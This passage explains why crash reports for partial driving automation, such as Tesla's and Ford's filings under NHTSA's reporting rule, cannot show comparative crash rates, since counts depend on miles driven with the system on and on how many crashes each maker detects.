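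The study covered model years 2013 to 2019, so it may not apply to newer systems. It also compared cars by whether they had partial automation, not by whether it was on. If drivers use partial automation for a tenth of the driving in which crashes occur, and it prevents 20% of crashes during that time, total crashes would fall by only 2%, which would be very hard to detect. A 20% increase during use would be just as hard to detect. The result is therefore good evidence against a large overall benefit, but weak evidence about how the system affects crashes while it is engaged.

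Crash reports could in principle fill this gap. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The crash must have involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, three of them fatal, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each.

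These numbers do not show that Teslas crash more often. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reported crashes = crashes per mile × miles with the system on × share of crashes the maker learns about

Suppose two makers' systems each have one reportable crash per million miles. If the first maker's customers drive a billion miles with the system on and the maker learns of 90% of the crashes, it reports 900. If the second maker's customers drive 100 million miles with the system on and the maker learns of 10% of the crashes, it reports 10. The first maker reports 90 times as many crashes, although both systems have the same crash rate.

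Manufacturers differ greatly in the share of crashes they learn about. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents from data that the cars sent automatically. Ford attributed at most two of its 35 to such data, because its programs did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Since Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes, less serious ones have probably gone unreported.

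Even with better detection, the number of miles driven with partial automation on would still be unknown. A fair comparison with manual driving requires that number, as well as manual crash rates on similar roads, because drivers use partial automation mostly where driving is easy. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers report those miles. It closed the recommendation in 2026 as not acceptably carried out, and the replacement covers data on engagement, alerts and faults, but not mileage.
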